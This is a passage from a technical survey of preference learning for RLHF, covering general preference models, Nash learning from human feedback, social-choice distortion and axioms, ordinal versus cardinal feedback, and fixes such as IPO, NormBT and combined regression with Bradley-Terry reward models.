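The most direct remedy is to train a network that reads both responses together and estimates the chance that an annotator prefers the first. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then training it on human comparisons. This model doesn't have to give each response its own score, so it can learn any pattern of choices, including a cycle.

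A pairwise preference model takes a lot of computation to use on many responses. A scalar reward model can rank 500 responses by scoring each one once, whereas a pairwise model has 124,750 pairs to compare if it covers them all. The pairwise model's prediction can also change when the two responses swap places in the prompt.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with what they call a general preference model. The network reads each response once and outputs a short list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers per response, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B,

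log-odds of preferring A to B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B flips the sign, so the order of presentation makes no difference. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Each response can be pictured as an arrow on a sheet of paper. It beats any other response whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three arrows of length 0.68, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, reproduce the 60% cycle. With enough numbers per response, the model can represent any set of log-odds among a given number of responses.

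Zhang and colleagues tested the model on cycles they built from multi-criteria ratings of responses. It predicted 100% of the choices, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted 50% to 63%. This gap was nearly guaranteed, since no ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. The experiment shows that a network can learn cycles when they exist, but not that they are common in human data.

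Results on ordinary preference data are mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that the general preference model beat the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, which tests whether a model favours the better of two responses, by 7.4 percentage points with a 2-billion-parameter base model and 1.3 points with an 8-billion one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. At 8 billion parameters, the Bradley-Terry model scored 70.10% and the general preference model 70.08%. At 2 billion, the general model was slightly ahead or slightly behind, depending on how many numbers it used to represent each response.

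Huang and colleagues also found that the two-number version cannot represent a fourth response, D, that beats all three members of the cycle. The other three arrows would all have to lie within half a turn of D's, on the same side, but they are spread evenly around the circle. Using more numbers helps, but the researchers prove that for any fixed amount, there is still some cycle for which the method cannot represent a response that beats every member.

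Their own model combines the two approaches by setting the log-odds equal to a difference in scores plus a cyclic term. D can then rank above the cycle if its score is high enough. On RewardBench 2, this hybrid scored 70.95% at 8 billion parameters, less than a point above Bradley-Terry, and 57.63% at 2 billion, where Bradley-Terry scored 55.93%.

Policies trained with these models show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a policy's responses with those of a reference model. After three rounds of training, the general preference model gave a higher raw win rate than Bradley-Terry in all four set-ups (two model sizes and two training algorithms), but its policies' answers were 17% to 65% longer. Bradley-Terry had the higher win rate in all four once the benchmark corrected for length, which is known to sway such judges.

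Huang and colleagues report larger gains. With the 2-billion-parameter preference models, their hybrid reached a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, compared with 40.9% for Bradley-Terry. The hybrid policy also used a new training schedule, so the preference model doesn't account for the whole difference.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Without scores, the policy needs a new goal, because there is no longer a number to maximise. Munos and colleagues propose looking for a policy whose responses hold up against those of every other policy:

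π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π preferred to π′)

Here P(π preferred to π′) is the chance that annotators prefer a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. For each candidate policy π, the formula takes the win rate against its strongest opponent π′, then selects the candidate for which that rate is highest. This is a game between two players with opposite interests, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Because the rules are the same for both players, an equilibrium policy wins at least 50% of the time against any opponent. Munos and colleagues call the approach Nash learning from human feedback.

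For the 60% cycle, the solution takes a few lines. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes the game as a matrix of pairwise preference probabilities, which makes it easy to read off how a policy does against each response. Let the policy give A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its chances of winning are

- 0.5 + 0.1(c − b) against an opponent that always gives A
- 0.5 + 0.1(a − c) against one that always gives B
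- 0.5 + 0.1(b − a) against one that always gives C.

None of these win rates can fall below 0.5, so c must be at least b, a at least c, and b at least a, which means all three are equal. The Nash policy therefore gives each response a third of the time and wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent. A policy that always gave A would lose 60% of the time to one that always gave C.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that such a mixed policy exists even when no single response beats all the others. If one response does, the Nash policy always gives that response.

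Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture represents a divided population better than a scalar reward does. They describe three groups of annotators whose pooled preferences form a cycle. If one group is slightly smaller than the other two, one response gets a slightly higher Bradley-Terry score, and a policy that maximises reward gives only that response. If the same group is slightly larger, the policy switches entirely to another response. The Nash policy barely changes between the two cases. With groups of 30%, 35% and 35%, its three probabilities are also about 30%, 35% and 35%. But their example leaves out the KL penalty. With a reasonably strong penalty, such small score gaps would hardly change an ordinary RLHF policy either.

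### Training towards the equilibrium

The obvious way to find the equilibrium is self-play, in which the policy trains against its own latest version. When preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. If it mostly gives A, the next version learns to give C, and the version after that learns to give B. According to *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), standard methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium. Using that average would mean storing and running many copies of a language model.

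Munos and colleagues get around this by adding a KL penalty for both players and having the policy play against a blend of itself and the starting model. The policy's reward is the preference model's estimate of its chance of winning. They prove that, for a small set of responses, the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty rather than the original game. Wang and colleagues aim for the original game's equilibrium by regularly replacing the reference model in the penalty with the current policy, which requires keeping only one extra model.

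Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising text, with a large language model as the judge. The best version gave the starting model a weight of 12.5% in the blend and beat an ordinary RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. Pure self-play beat the same policy 48.9% of the time, and a version with a weight of 75% did so only 28.4% of the time. They warn that this is not a fair comparison of the two approaches, because one used a preference model and the other a reward model, and the quality of each affects the result.

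The choice of training opponent matters a great deal. A policy that trained only against the starting model beat it 94% of the time but won just 15% of its comparisons with the RLHF policy. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in safety training. After three rounds of self-play, their policy won 79.5% of comparisons with the starting model and lost 9.6%. A policy trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won 30.1%. They conclude that training with a preference model risks overfitting to the opponent, just as ordinary RLHF risks overfitting to the reward model.

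Their method also did better than PPO and an iterative version of DPO on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of general ability. But their preference model's average accuracy over the four parts of RewardBench was 87.0%, hardly better than the 86.3% of a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same data. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the training procedure rather than from capturing preferences that a single score can't represent.

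### Differences that annotators did not notice

General preference models and Nash learning change only how developers use the votes. They would help in Xing's example, where Bradley-Terry put B above A. A preference model can reproduce all three percentages, and the Nash policy would always give A because A beats both its rivals. That is the correct result in this example because the majorities were right.

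Annotators might compare a correct response with one that has a hidden error but a smoother style. If the correct response is worth 2 points more, attention is 0.1, and the default is −0.6 because its writing is clumsier, the log-odds of choosing it are 0.1 × 2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so only about 40% of annotators pick it. A perfect preference model would predict that 40%, and the Nash policy would always give the response with the error.

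Xing makes explicit that a general preference learner may estimate the observed choices correctly, including cycles, but that those choices don't determine the values behind them. For any values assigned to the responses and any levels of attention, some set of defaults will reproduce the votes exactly. With enough freedom in the defaults, even the opposite ranking fits equally well. A larger network or more votes of the same kind can't settle which explanation is true. Assuming there are no defaults would determine which response in each pair has the higher value, but not by how much.

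Telling a close call from an overlooked difference requires another measurement, such as response time. Xing analysed response times from an existing experiment where 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits per judgement), while their response times carried 0.035 bits. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

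Those bars had a visible, measurable right answer, and nobody has shown that decision time works as well for chatbot responses. An annotator who misses an error may decide as quickly as one who sees a large difference. Giving annotators more time or tools for checking would address the problem more directly, by increasing their attention on the comparisons where it is low.

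## What is lost when only rankings are collected and pooled

A pairwise comparison doesn't record who made it or how strongly they preferred the response they chose. Either omission can cause the wrong response to rank first, even if every annotator notices everything that matters and the pooled preferences contain no cycle. Omitting the annotator's identity can cause this error when annotators disagree, while omitting the strength of the preference can cause it even with a single annotator who never makes a mistake.

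### A majority with little at stake

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they were following. They imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users which answers they prefer, most of whom come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This benefits most users slightly but deprives low-income students of information they need to work out how to pay for college.

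Suppose there are 80 high-income students and 20 low-income ones, and that each always picks the response worth more to them.

| Response | Value to each of the 80 | Value to each of the 20 | Average value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 180 |
| Tips on campus visits | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 80 |
| Grant information | 4 | 30 | 9.2 | 40 |

The last column gives each response's Borda count, computed here from rank positions. A student's first choice earns 2 points, the second 1 and the third none. Essay advice has the highest count by a wide margin, although grant information has the highest average value.

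As the previous section mentioned, a Bradley-Terry fit to equally common pairs ranks responses by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the hidden context. The reason lies in the training loss. At its minimum, the slope with respect to every score is zero, which for response A means

Σ σ(r_A − r_B) = Σ P(A preferred to B)

where both sums run over all the other responses B. The fitted model therefore predicts the right total of wins for each response, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores have to follow the order of actual wins. Those wins are the Borda points: if every student compared every pair, essay advice would win 180 times.

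More comparisons of the same kind would not expose the mistake. If the grant were worth 3 to low-income students instead of 30, they would make the same choices, but the grant's average value would be 3.8 and the Borda ranking would be correct. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of average values from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

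Except with some unusual distributions, pooling does no harm if people's deviations from the average value are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The cases in the table don't meet this condition because opinions of the grant vary far more than opinions of essay advice.

Average value may not be the right goal either. A Borda count typically gives extreme values less weight than an average does, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. But Borda counts also reward insincere answers. A student who wants the grant to win can help it by falsely marking essay advice, its strongest rival, as worse than the tips on campus visits.

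### How much pooling can cost

Voting theorists measure this kind of loss by a ratio called distortion. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies it to RLHF. Distortion here is the average value that users would get from the best possible policy divided by the average value they get from the trained one, in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 1 means that the trained policy always does as well as the best possible one.

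In this model, each user values every response between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, choosing A over B with probability σ(β(u_A − u_B)). Here u_A and u_B are the user's values for the two responses, and β measures how consistently users pick the one they value more. With β at 5, a user who finds one response perfect and the other worthless picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Weaker preferences produce choices closer to an even split, so vote shares carry some information about how strong preferences are.

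Pooled comparisons don't carry enough information about how strong preferences are, because the logistic curve flattens as differences in value grow. Suppose a fifth of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. If β, which multiplies the difference in value, is 5, the minority picks A 99% of the time and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons. Every response therefore looks equally good, even though A's average value is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but the rate at which it picks A is only four times as far from 50%.

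If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can find A except by luck. Gölz and colleagues use populations like this one to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and close to β/2 when β is large. The limit rises with β because the more reliably people choose what they prefer, the less their choices reveal about how much they prefer it.

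Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats, achieves this limit exactly. RLHF and DPO do worse. Without a constraint on KL divergence, their distortion for large β is at least about β and at most of the order of β². With a KL constraint, their distortion can grow exponentially in β, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it is unbounded.

The exponential case depends on a mismatch between the comparisons and the policy. Almost all the comparisons involve a response C that the starting model hardly ever gives. The reward model fits those comparisons by sacrificing accuracy on the rare ones between A and B, but the KL limit then restricts the policy to A and B. Developers avoid this mismatch if they sample the responses for comparison from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can become in that case.

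### Unanimity and majority rule

One can also judge voting rules by conditions that any reasonable rule should meet, which voting theorists call axioms, rather than by average value. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) traces this approach to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow wanted a rule that always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two. With three or more options, the only rule that does all this is one that follows a single voter and ignores everyone else. Every practical method therefore violates at least one of these conditions.

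*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires A to rank above B if everyone prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires the method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. In Xing's example from the previous section, the majority was right about every pair but the fitted scores put B above A, which violates the second axiom.

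Ge and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit can violate both the unanimity and majority axioms when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Other common loss functions have the same defect. If each response had its own free score, the fit would respect unanimity and could violate only the majority axiom. But because all responses share the same weights, the best overall fit may misorder two responses even when everyone prefers the same one. Developers usually train the features along with the weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover most real reward models.

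The same researchers designed a rule that meets both axioms. It builds on the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each response beats by majority vote. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that is easier to implement and violates the axioms less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model does.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that RLHF works well despite failing such basic tests because developers, to limit annotation costs, usually pay for only one judgement per pair. Each recorded preference is then 100% or 0%. If exactly one annotator judges every pair of responses to a prompt, a response's average win rate depends only on how many rivals it beat, so the Borda count and the Copeland rule agree. Under this assumption, Xiao and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit satisfies pairwise majority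 consistency and gives the top score to any response that beats all the others. The fit can still violate Pareto optimality if the recorded choices form a cycle.

They call this good behaviour "largely incidental" because it would disappear if developers collected several judgements per pair. For that case, they recommend taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. If every annotator ranks all the responses, voting first satisfies both of Ge and colleagues' axioms.

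The defence covers only the recorded votes. If 60% of people prefer A to B and only one annotator compares them, there is a 40% chance that the annotator prefers B. RLHF will then rank B higher, which matches the recorded vote but not the preference of most people. A reward model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so it blends the views of different annotators on similar prompts even if no pair has more than one vote.

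Majority rule wouldn't help the low-income students either. Essay advice beats the grant by 80 votes to 20 and the tips on campus visits by 100 to 0, so the Copeland rule also ranks essay advice first. Taking a majority vote on each pair also discards the size of the majority, which was the only indication in the data of how strong the preferences were.

### One judge and many prompts

Using a single judge would end the disagreement, but the data still wouldn't show how much each choice matters. This is a problem because training that improves a language model's answers to some prompts can worsen its answers to others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts had a higher loss at the end than at the start.

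Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two candidate models and three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, and the other improves spelling and style on the other two. The second model wins two comparisons to one, even if the judge values the medical correction hundreds of times more. They prove that no algorithm given only ordinal feedback (which response is better) can always select the model that the judge likes best. That would require cardinal feedback (how much better the response is).

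Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show how large the loss can be. They treat training as an election in which each prompt is a voter and each strategy for answering is a candidate. The judge's ranking of the answers to a prompt serves as that prompt's ballot. One version of their example looks like this:

| Strategy | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total value | Borda points |
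|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The model can't tell the three prompts apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. C would be best, but the Borda count selects A. Zhao and colleagues call C a compromise candidate because it does well on every prompt but never comes first. Majority rule wouldn't select C either, since A beats C on two of the three prompts. If the model could recognise each prompt, it would use A on the first two and B on the third, and rankings would be enough to make those choices.

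### The square-root theorem

Zhao and colleagues extend the example to a general theorem about a simplified form of training. They assume that a language model gets all its strategies from pretraining, and that later training only changes which strategy it uses for which prompts. They also assume that the language model sorts prompts into far fewer internal categories than there are prompts, so it can't learn the ideal strategy for each one. In support, they cite findings that reasoning behaviours already exist in base models and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well. If later training does create new strategies, the theorem doesn't directly apply.

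According to the theorem, for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some set of values for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computing power and unlimited error-free comparisons.

The proof is easiest to follow for a model that has 100 strategies and can't distinguish between prompts. The prompts are in ten equal groups, each with a different favourite strategy. The rankings show the ten favourites but not how much each one matters. Whatever mixture of strategies the algorithm chooses, it uses at least one of the ten favourites no more than a tenth of the time.

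Suppose this neglected strategy is worth 1 on the prompts where it ranks first, and all others are worth almost nothing there. On all other prompts, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings. A model that uses each top-ranked strategy a tenth of the time averages 0.019, while one that always uses the neglected strategy averages 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the ratio is about 51.

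In the proof, these values are chosen based on what the algorithm did, which makes the test about as unfavourable as possible. The proof shows that rankings alone can't guarantee a good result, but it is weak evidence about typical tasks, where strategies that come first on many prompts are often also the most valuable. Because no one can count the strategies in a real language model, the theorem also doesn't predict a loss for any particular system.

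*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) provides some evidence on typical losses, although its voters are people rather than prompts. It uses 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate error-free choices between pairs, then measures the value of the result with the same ratings. Distortion has no theoretical upper limit in this setting, but Nash learning's measured distortion averaged only 1.28 for the worst-off of six groups. However, serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, so there was little to lose. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than choosing among all the answers a language model could give.

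### Can errors reveal strength?

If a judge's errors followed the logistic curve exactly, repeated comparisons would reveal the differences in value, and the square-root theorem would no longer apply.

Zhao and colleagues doubt that errors are so informative, because a developer would have to know in advance how the error rate depends on the strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum add that people will almost always prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake and almost always prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both preference rates are close to 100%, so Bradley-Terry treats the two improvements as equally important.

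The worst-case loss also depends on the exact form of the model. If the strengths in Bradley and Terry's original formula, p_A / (p_A + p_B), are the values themselves rather than exponentials of them, only their ratio affects the judge's choices. A prompt whose answers are worth 0.02 and 0.01 then produces the same votes as one whose answers are worth 1 and 0.5. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss then grows in proportion to the number of strategies, not just its square root.

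### Why rankings can penalise backtracking

Zhao and colleagues argue that useful reasoning habits are often compromise candidates. Their main example is backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a solution to recheck or redo a step. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify DeepSeek-R1's backtracking on ten problems and found that the vast majority of it corrected nothing. A model that can't tell when it has made a mistake may still do best by checking often, even though on any one problem the check usually just makes the answer longer.

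To test whether annotators penalise backtracking, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer 50 questions from the MATH benchmark and 50 from LiveBench ten times each. They then used Gemini 2.0 Pro as an annotator to compare correct answers that backtracked with correct answers that didn't. With instructions modelled on InstructGPT's, it preferred the direct answer 78% of the time on MATH and 52% on LiveBench, where it preferred backtracking 41% of the time. When the prompt only asked which solution was better, it preferred the direct answer 94% of the time on MATH and 70% on LiveBench. Length explains only part of this preference, because the annotator still favoured direct answers when the researchers compared the shortest answer of each kind.

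It is reasonable, though, to prefer the more direct of two correct answers. The experiment also left out cases where backtracking prevents a wrong answer. Suppose a direct style solves 80% of problems, and backtracking solves those plus another 15%. Annotators always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, choose the direct answer 78% of the time when both are correct, and split evenly when both are wrong. The direct style then wins about 65% of comparisons even though it solves fewer problems.

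On harder problems the result can reverse. If the direct style solves 30% of problems and backtracking solves those plus another 30%, backtracking wins 57% of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for problems the model usually gets right anyway. A reward of 1 for each correct answer would favour backtracking in both cases.

Developers could tell annotators not to penalise backtracking. But as Zhao and colleagues note, this works only if the developers already know which habits are useful, and training on outcomes is supposed to reveal that.

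### Distributions, groups and ratings

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of values for each response. In the simplest version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model. A large s suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the response.

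The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. A version of the new method that predicts probabilities for a fixed set of values did so for 32.1% when each response was scored by its predicted mean. When the researchers instead used the bottom 1% of the predicted range, the rate was 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

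This approach penalises responses that people disagree about, which makes sense when the disagreement is about harm. But it could push the Pell Grant response even lower, because that response is the most divisive in the example. The method still learns only from comparisons, so it can detect disagreement but not who has more at stake.

If the developer knows which group a user belongs to, the policy can give different groups different responses. In the earlier example, giving grant information to the 20 low-income students and essay advice to the rest would raise the average value from 9.2 to 10.8. Brodkey and colleagues developed an algorithm for groups that overlap, such as older people and coffee experts. Given enough comparisons, it achieves Gölz and colleagues' optimal bound for every group at once. In the coffee study, it reduced the distortion for the worst-off group from 1.28 to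 1.08. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen different personas, and the distortion fell from 1.36 to 1.07. But the developer has to define the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to.

Groups don't help with trade-offs between prompts. The obvious remedy for those is to ask how much better a response is. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that fitting a reward to numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average value even when there is hidden context. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a modest number of ratings may be enough, for example to flag especially poor responses. They cite a result from voting theory that distortion stays below a constant if the number of ratings per voter grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. In their analogy, each prompt would therefore need some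 ratings in addition to its rankings.

Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal feedback by asking annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with another. Five annotators judged more than 25,000 pairs and reported that each judgement took about 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained with DPO on the choices alone. That test favours the model trained on amounts, because only that model had seen the kind of number being predicted, but Whitfill and Slocum report that it also did better on Arena-Hard.

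Adding up ratings from different people still requires a way to compare their scales. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. In the Pell Grant example, a low-income student gains 28 points from seeing the grant instead of essay advice, while a high-income student loses 2 points. If the students rated only the three responses in that example, the division would change the gain to 2.1 and the loss to 2.4, and the majority would win again. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem in their theory by treating the developer's preferences as the target.

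## Errors in the fitted reward and what optimisation does to them

A reward model can go wrong even if its comparisons record everything that matters. The fitting procedure may turn sound comparisons into scores that are too extreme, or learn much more from some comparisons than from others. An accurate fit may also reproduce a fault in the data, such as annotators' liking for flattery. Training a policy on the scores magnifies both kinds of error, because it makes high-scoring responses more likely whether or not their scores are correct.

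### When one response always wins

The score gap is the log-odds of the preference, so a 75% preference gives a gap of 1.1 and a 99% preference gives a gap of 4.6. If every annotator picks A, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Unanimous judgements are common because developers collect so few per pair. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three annotators will all pick A about half the time. Azar and colleagues raised this problem in 2023, arguing, according to *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), that a few observations can wrongly suggest that the true preference is 100%.

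The KL penalty cannot offset an infinite reward gap between A and B. The best policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(gap/β), and a larger β can bring this factor close to 1 only if the gap is finite. The table shows how often the best policy produces A when the starting model is equally likely to produce A or B.

| Preference for A | Score gap | Bradley-Terry, β = 1 | Bradley-Terry, β = 5 | IPO, τ = 1 |
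|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 75% | 55% | 56% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 99% | 71% | 62% |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 99.99% | 86% | 62% |
| 100% | infinite | 100% | 100% | 62% |

The last column shows the remedy that Azar and colleagues proposed, identity preference optimization (IPO). It maximises the chance of winning a comparison instead of a score:

P(response from π preferred to response from μ) − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

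Here μ is a fixed policy that supplies the opponents, and τ sets the strength of the penalty, as β does in RLHF. A chance of winning can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) shows that in the solution, each response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(w/τ), where w is its average chance of beating an opponent from μ. In the table, μ produces A and B equally often.

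In training, IPO replaces DPO's loss with

loss = average of (h − 1/(2τ))²

where h measures how far training has raised the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the starting model. DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, while IPO's loss is lowest at 1/(2τ) and rises again beyond it. With τ at 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the preferred response's odds by about 148 and no more.

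DPO is more exposed to the problem than RLHF with a separate reward model. A reward model shares its weights across many comparisons and usually trains for only one pass, so the gaps between its rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this limit. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an experiment on a small artificial choice problem in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO avoided it.

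*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's fixed target can be too small to reverse the starting model's ranking of two responses. With τ at 0.5, the target multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 2.7. If the starting model was ten times as likely to give the rejected response, a policy that meets the target exactly still gives it 3.7 times as often as the preferred one. The IPO loss also constrains only the relative probabilities of responses in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a policy can minimise this loss while giving a response that is absent from the data and that the starting model would never produce, which makes the KL divergence from the starting model unbounded.

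Near-certain preferences also make a reward model's other predictions unstable. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, imagine a dataset in which A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. Two training runs each miss the first figure by 1%, one learning 99.99% and the other 98.01%. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that A beats B are the odds that A beats C multiplied by the odds that C beats B. The first run therefore predicts odds of 9,999 × 2/98, or about 204 to 1, while the second predicts roughly even odds. (The paper gives the first prediction as 96%, but its formula yields 99.5%.) Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this weakness affects every model, including Thurstone's, in which the preference probability rises smoothly with the score gap and approaches 0 and 1 only as the gap becomes infinite.

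### Pairs that look alike to the network

The second fault of the fit concerns which comparisons the network learns from. A scalar reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the response's embedding. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that one comparison changes those weights by an amount proportional to

(1 − σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)) × distance between the two embeddings

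The first factor is the prediction error, which the first section's table listed as the pull on the network. The second factor does not depend on whether the network ranks the pair correctly. Under a smoothness assumption, their product also limits how much the comparison can change the rest of the network.

Suppose the network ranks two pairs wrongly by 2 points each, so the first factor is 0.88 for both. If the embeddings are 10 units apart in the first pair and 1 unit apart in the second, the updates have sizes 8.8 and 0.88. A third pair that the network already ranks correctly by 2 points, with embeddings 10 units apart, produces an update of 1.2, so the network learns more from this pair than from the second, which it ranks wrongly.

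Two programs that differ by a single bug have nearly the same embedding, while those of a refusal and a harmful answer are far apart. On RewardBench, Xie and colleagues found that reasoning pairs were closest together and produced the weakest updates. Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its embeddings, relative to a running average. They tested it on two small base models, each trained on two datasets of 80,000 pairs. Accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four cases, for example from 75.4% to 80.7% for Gemma 2B. The overall RewardBench score rose by only 1 to 2 points, and some scores for chat and safety fell slightly. On the harder RewardBench 2, one model improved from 30.1% to 34.2%.

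Other ways of changing the size of the updates worked less well. In the Gemma test, gradient clipping, which caps very large updates, brought reasoning accuracy to 78.0%. Label smoothing, which treats the recorded winner as, say, 95% certain instead of 100%, lowered it to 72.3%. Label smoothing would also prevent the infinite gap, since a 95% preference needs a gap of only 2.9, but it weakens the updates from every pair, including pairs whose updates are already too weak.

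Replacing the logistic curve wouldn't remove the bias. If a loss depends only on the difference between two scores, and the scores are weighted sums of embeddings, then its gradient with respect to the weights has the difference between the embeddings as a factor. A reward model based on Thurstone's curve would therefore also favour pairs whose embeddings are far apart.

### Using the strength of a preference

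The standard loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Regression avoids this by training the network to predict annotators' ratings of single responses. Until 2024 nobody could compare the two methods fairly, because they require data in different formats. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA solved this by collecting both ratings and preferences for the same pairs of responses. Usually three to five annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, then said which response in the pair was better and by how much. The researchers discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, leaving 6,766 pairs to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

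| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The margin version subtracts the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, from the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses before computing the loss, so stronger preferences need larger gaps to reach the same loss. The scaled version multiplies the loss by the strength, so a preference of strength 3 counts as if it appeared in the data three times. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between comparisons and ratings matters little as long as training uses all the information that annotators gave. Discarding the strengths lowered Bradley-Terry's score by 1.2 points, four times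 the amount by which it trailed regression when it used them.

Combining the methods helped because ratings and preferences overlap only partly. When annotators gave two responses the same helpfulness rating, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Training the regression model further with scaled Bradley-Terry gained 0.7 points over regression alone. The final 0.4 points came from moving the network's weights further in the same direction as this second stage had.

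The combined model led the RewardBench ranking on 1 October 2024. Training Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct against it raised that model's Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 85.0 and made its responses 27% longer. The length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2.0 also rose, from 38.1 to 57.6, so length doesn't explain the whole gain.

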